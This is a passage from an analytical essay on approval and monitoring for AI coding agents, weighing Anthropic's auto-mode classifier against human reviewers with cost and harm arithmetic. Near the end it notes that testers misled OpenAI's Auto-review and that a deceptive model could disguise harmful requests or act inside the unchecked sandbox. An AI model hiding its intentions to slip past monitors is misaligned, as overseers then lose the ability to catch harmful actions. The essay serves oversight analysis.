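If all of this is true, the company should ask for fewer approvals. But a good record directly supports only the opening statement.

A low incident count can come from a safe agent or from careful reviewers, so the company needs at least a rough estimate of what share of the agent's errors reviewers catch. If it claims that its users review carefully, it can't also cite the low count as proof that the agent is safe.

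The agent may also behave differently when it needs fewer approvals. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. An agent that would have asked which branches to clean up may guess instead, so its raw error rate could rise even though the model is the same.

Users also give it different work. Anthropic says that auto mode makes it practical to leave an agent running for hours, and the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for overnight research. At Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests, though early adopters may have been more productive anyway. If the agent in the table took 25% more actions and its raw error rate doubled, about 27 harmful actions would run under automated review instead of 11. That is less than a third of the 86 under the average tester, but nearly three times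 the number under the careful person.

The possible damage can grow too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Experience with an agent that could only edit files is weak evidence of what it would do with a live database. The argument works best when the tasks and the agent's access stay the same.

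Anthropic's main argument for auto mode compares the shares of harmful actions that people and the classifier catch. If people let through 86.4% and the classifier lets through 11%, the classifier reduces the harm by the same proportion whether the agent proposes one harmful action in a hundred or one in a million. This is a much better argument than one based on a good record, because it doesn't require knowing the raw error rate.

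The comparison applies only to people who review like Anthropic's testers, and Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The comparison also shows only that one reviewer is better than another. To decide whether letting through 11% is acceptable, a company needs to know how many harmful actions its agent proposes and how bad they are.

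Whether the time saved is worth the additional harm depends on what it costs to have people read the requests. At the rate in OpenAI's illustration, where 7.2% of actions needed a decision, a million actions produce 72,000 requests. Reading each one for 20 seconds takes 400 hours and costs $36,000 at $90 an hour. If all 100 harmful proposals are among those requests, a careful person lets 10 through and the automated reviewer lets 11 through, so the company would be paying $36,000 to prevent one more harmful action. If the automated reviewer catches only 83% of the harmful proposals, the person prevents seven more, at about $5,100 each.

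Human approval is far too much work if it only prevents a mistake that someone can undo in ten minutes, but it is well worth it if it stops an agent from erasing a customer database that has no backup. When the harm is reversible, a company that relaxes approval and sees incidents rise can also restore the deleted files and bring the approval step back.

Two hypothetical teams show how much the conditions matter. Each team tests its reviewers on 100 harmful requests adapted from its agent's past mistakes, and each team's automated reviewer catches 80.

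The first team builds a website, keeps backups and gives the agent the same work as before. Its people caught 15 of the 100 requests. Switching to automated review would reduce the number that get through from 85 to 20, and the team can repair the damage from those 20. It should switch, even if it doesn't know how often its agent goes wrong.

The second team looks after a hospital's live database. Its reviewers caught 95 errors and let 5 through. Switching to fewer approvals would raise the number that get through to 20, and some of the damage might be permanent. Even a record with no incidents wouldn't be a good reason to switch, because the reviewers may be preventing incidents.

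### When a person should still review

Anthropic argues more broadly that requiring approval for every action is a poor way to supervise agents. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (ypyl, 2026) summarises the company's advice to policymakers as making it possible for people to intervene, instead of imposing rigid controls. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. It adds that reviewing commands was realistic only because most Claude Code users were developers. People who use agents for office work can't be expected to judge shell commands.

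The low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment supports this, because a rule requiring people to approve every action would not ensure that they check each one carefully.

In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. It also warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Users can write an ask rule to require approval for a chosen kind of command even in auto mode. These rules match the way a command begins, so they can miss the same operation written differently. For a firmer boundary, an organisation can block the command outright.

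OpenAI is similarly cautious. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it. They also say it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

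The programmer Simon Willison, writing the day after Anthropic's announcement, pointed out that auto mode still failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands. He accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he worried particularly about planted instructions and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Anthropic had commissioned the outside tests and published the findings in an article promoting its product.

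Auto mode allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. That is a serious objection to trusting it with irreversible actions, but not an argument for going back to ordinary manual approval. The testers denied only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so adding them as a second check would have reduced the share that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. A careful reviewer who knew the project might have caught many more, which is a reason to save such reviewers' attention for the actions that matter most.

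Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic also argues for limiting what an agent can reach, because any reviewer that relies on judgment will miss something. When it added a sandbox to Claude Code, approval requests fell by 84%. The sandbox let the agent write files in the user's workspace but gave it no network access by default, so an agent confined to it could not have deleted branches on a server, even if it misunderstood the request.
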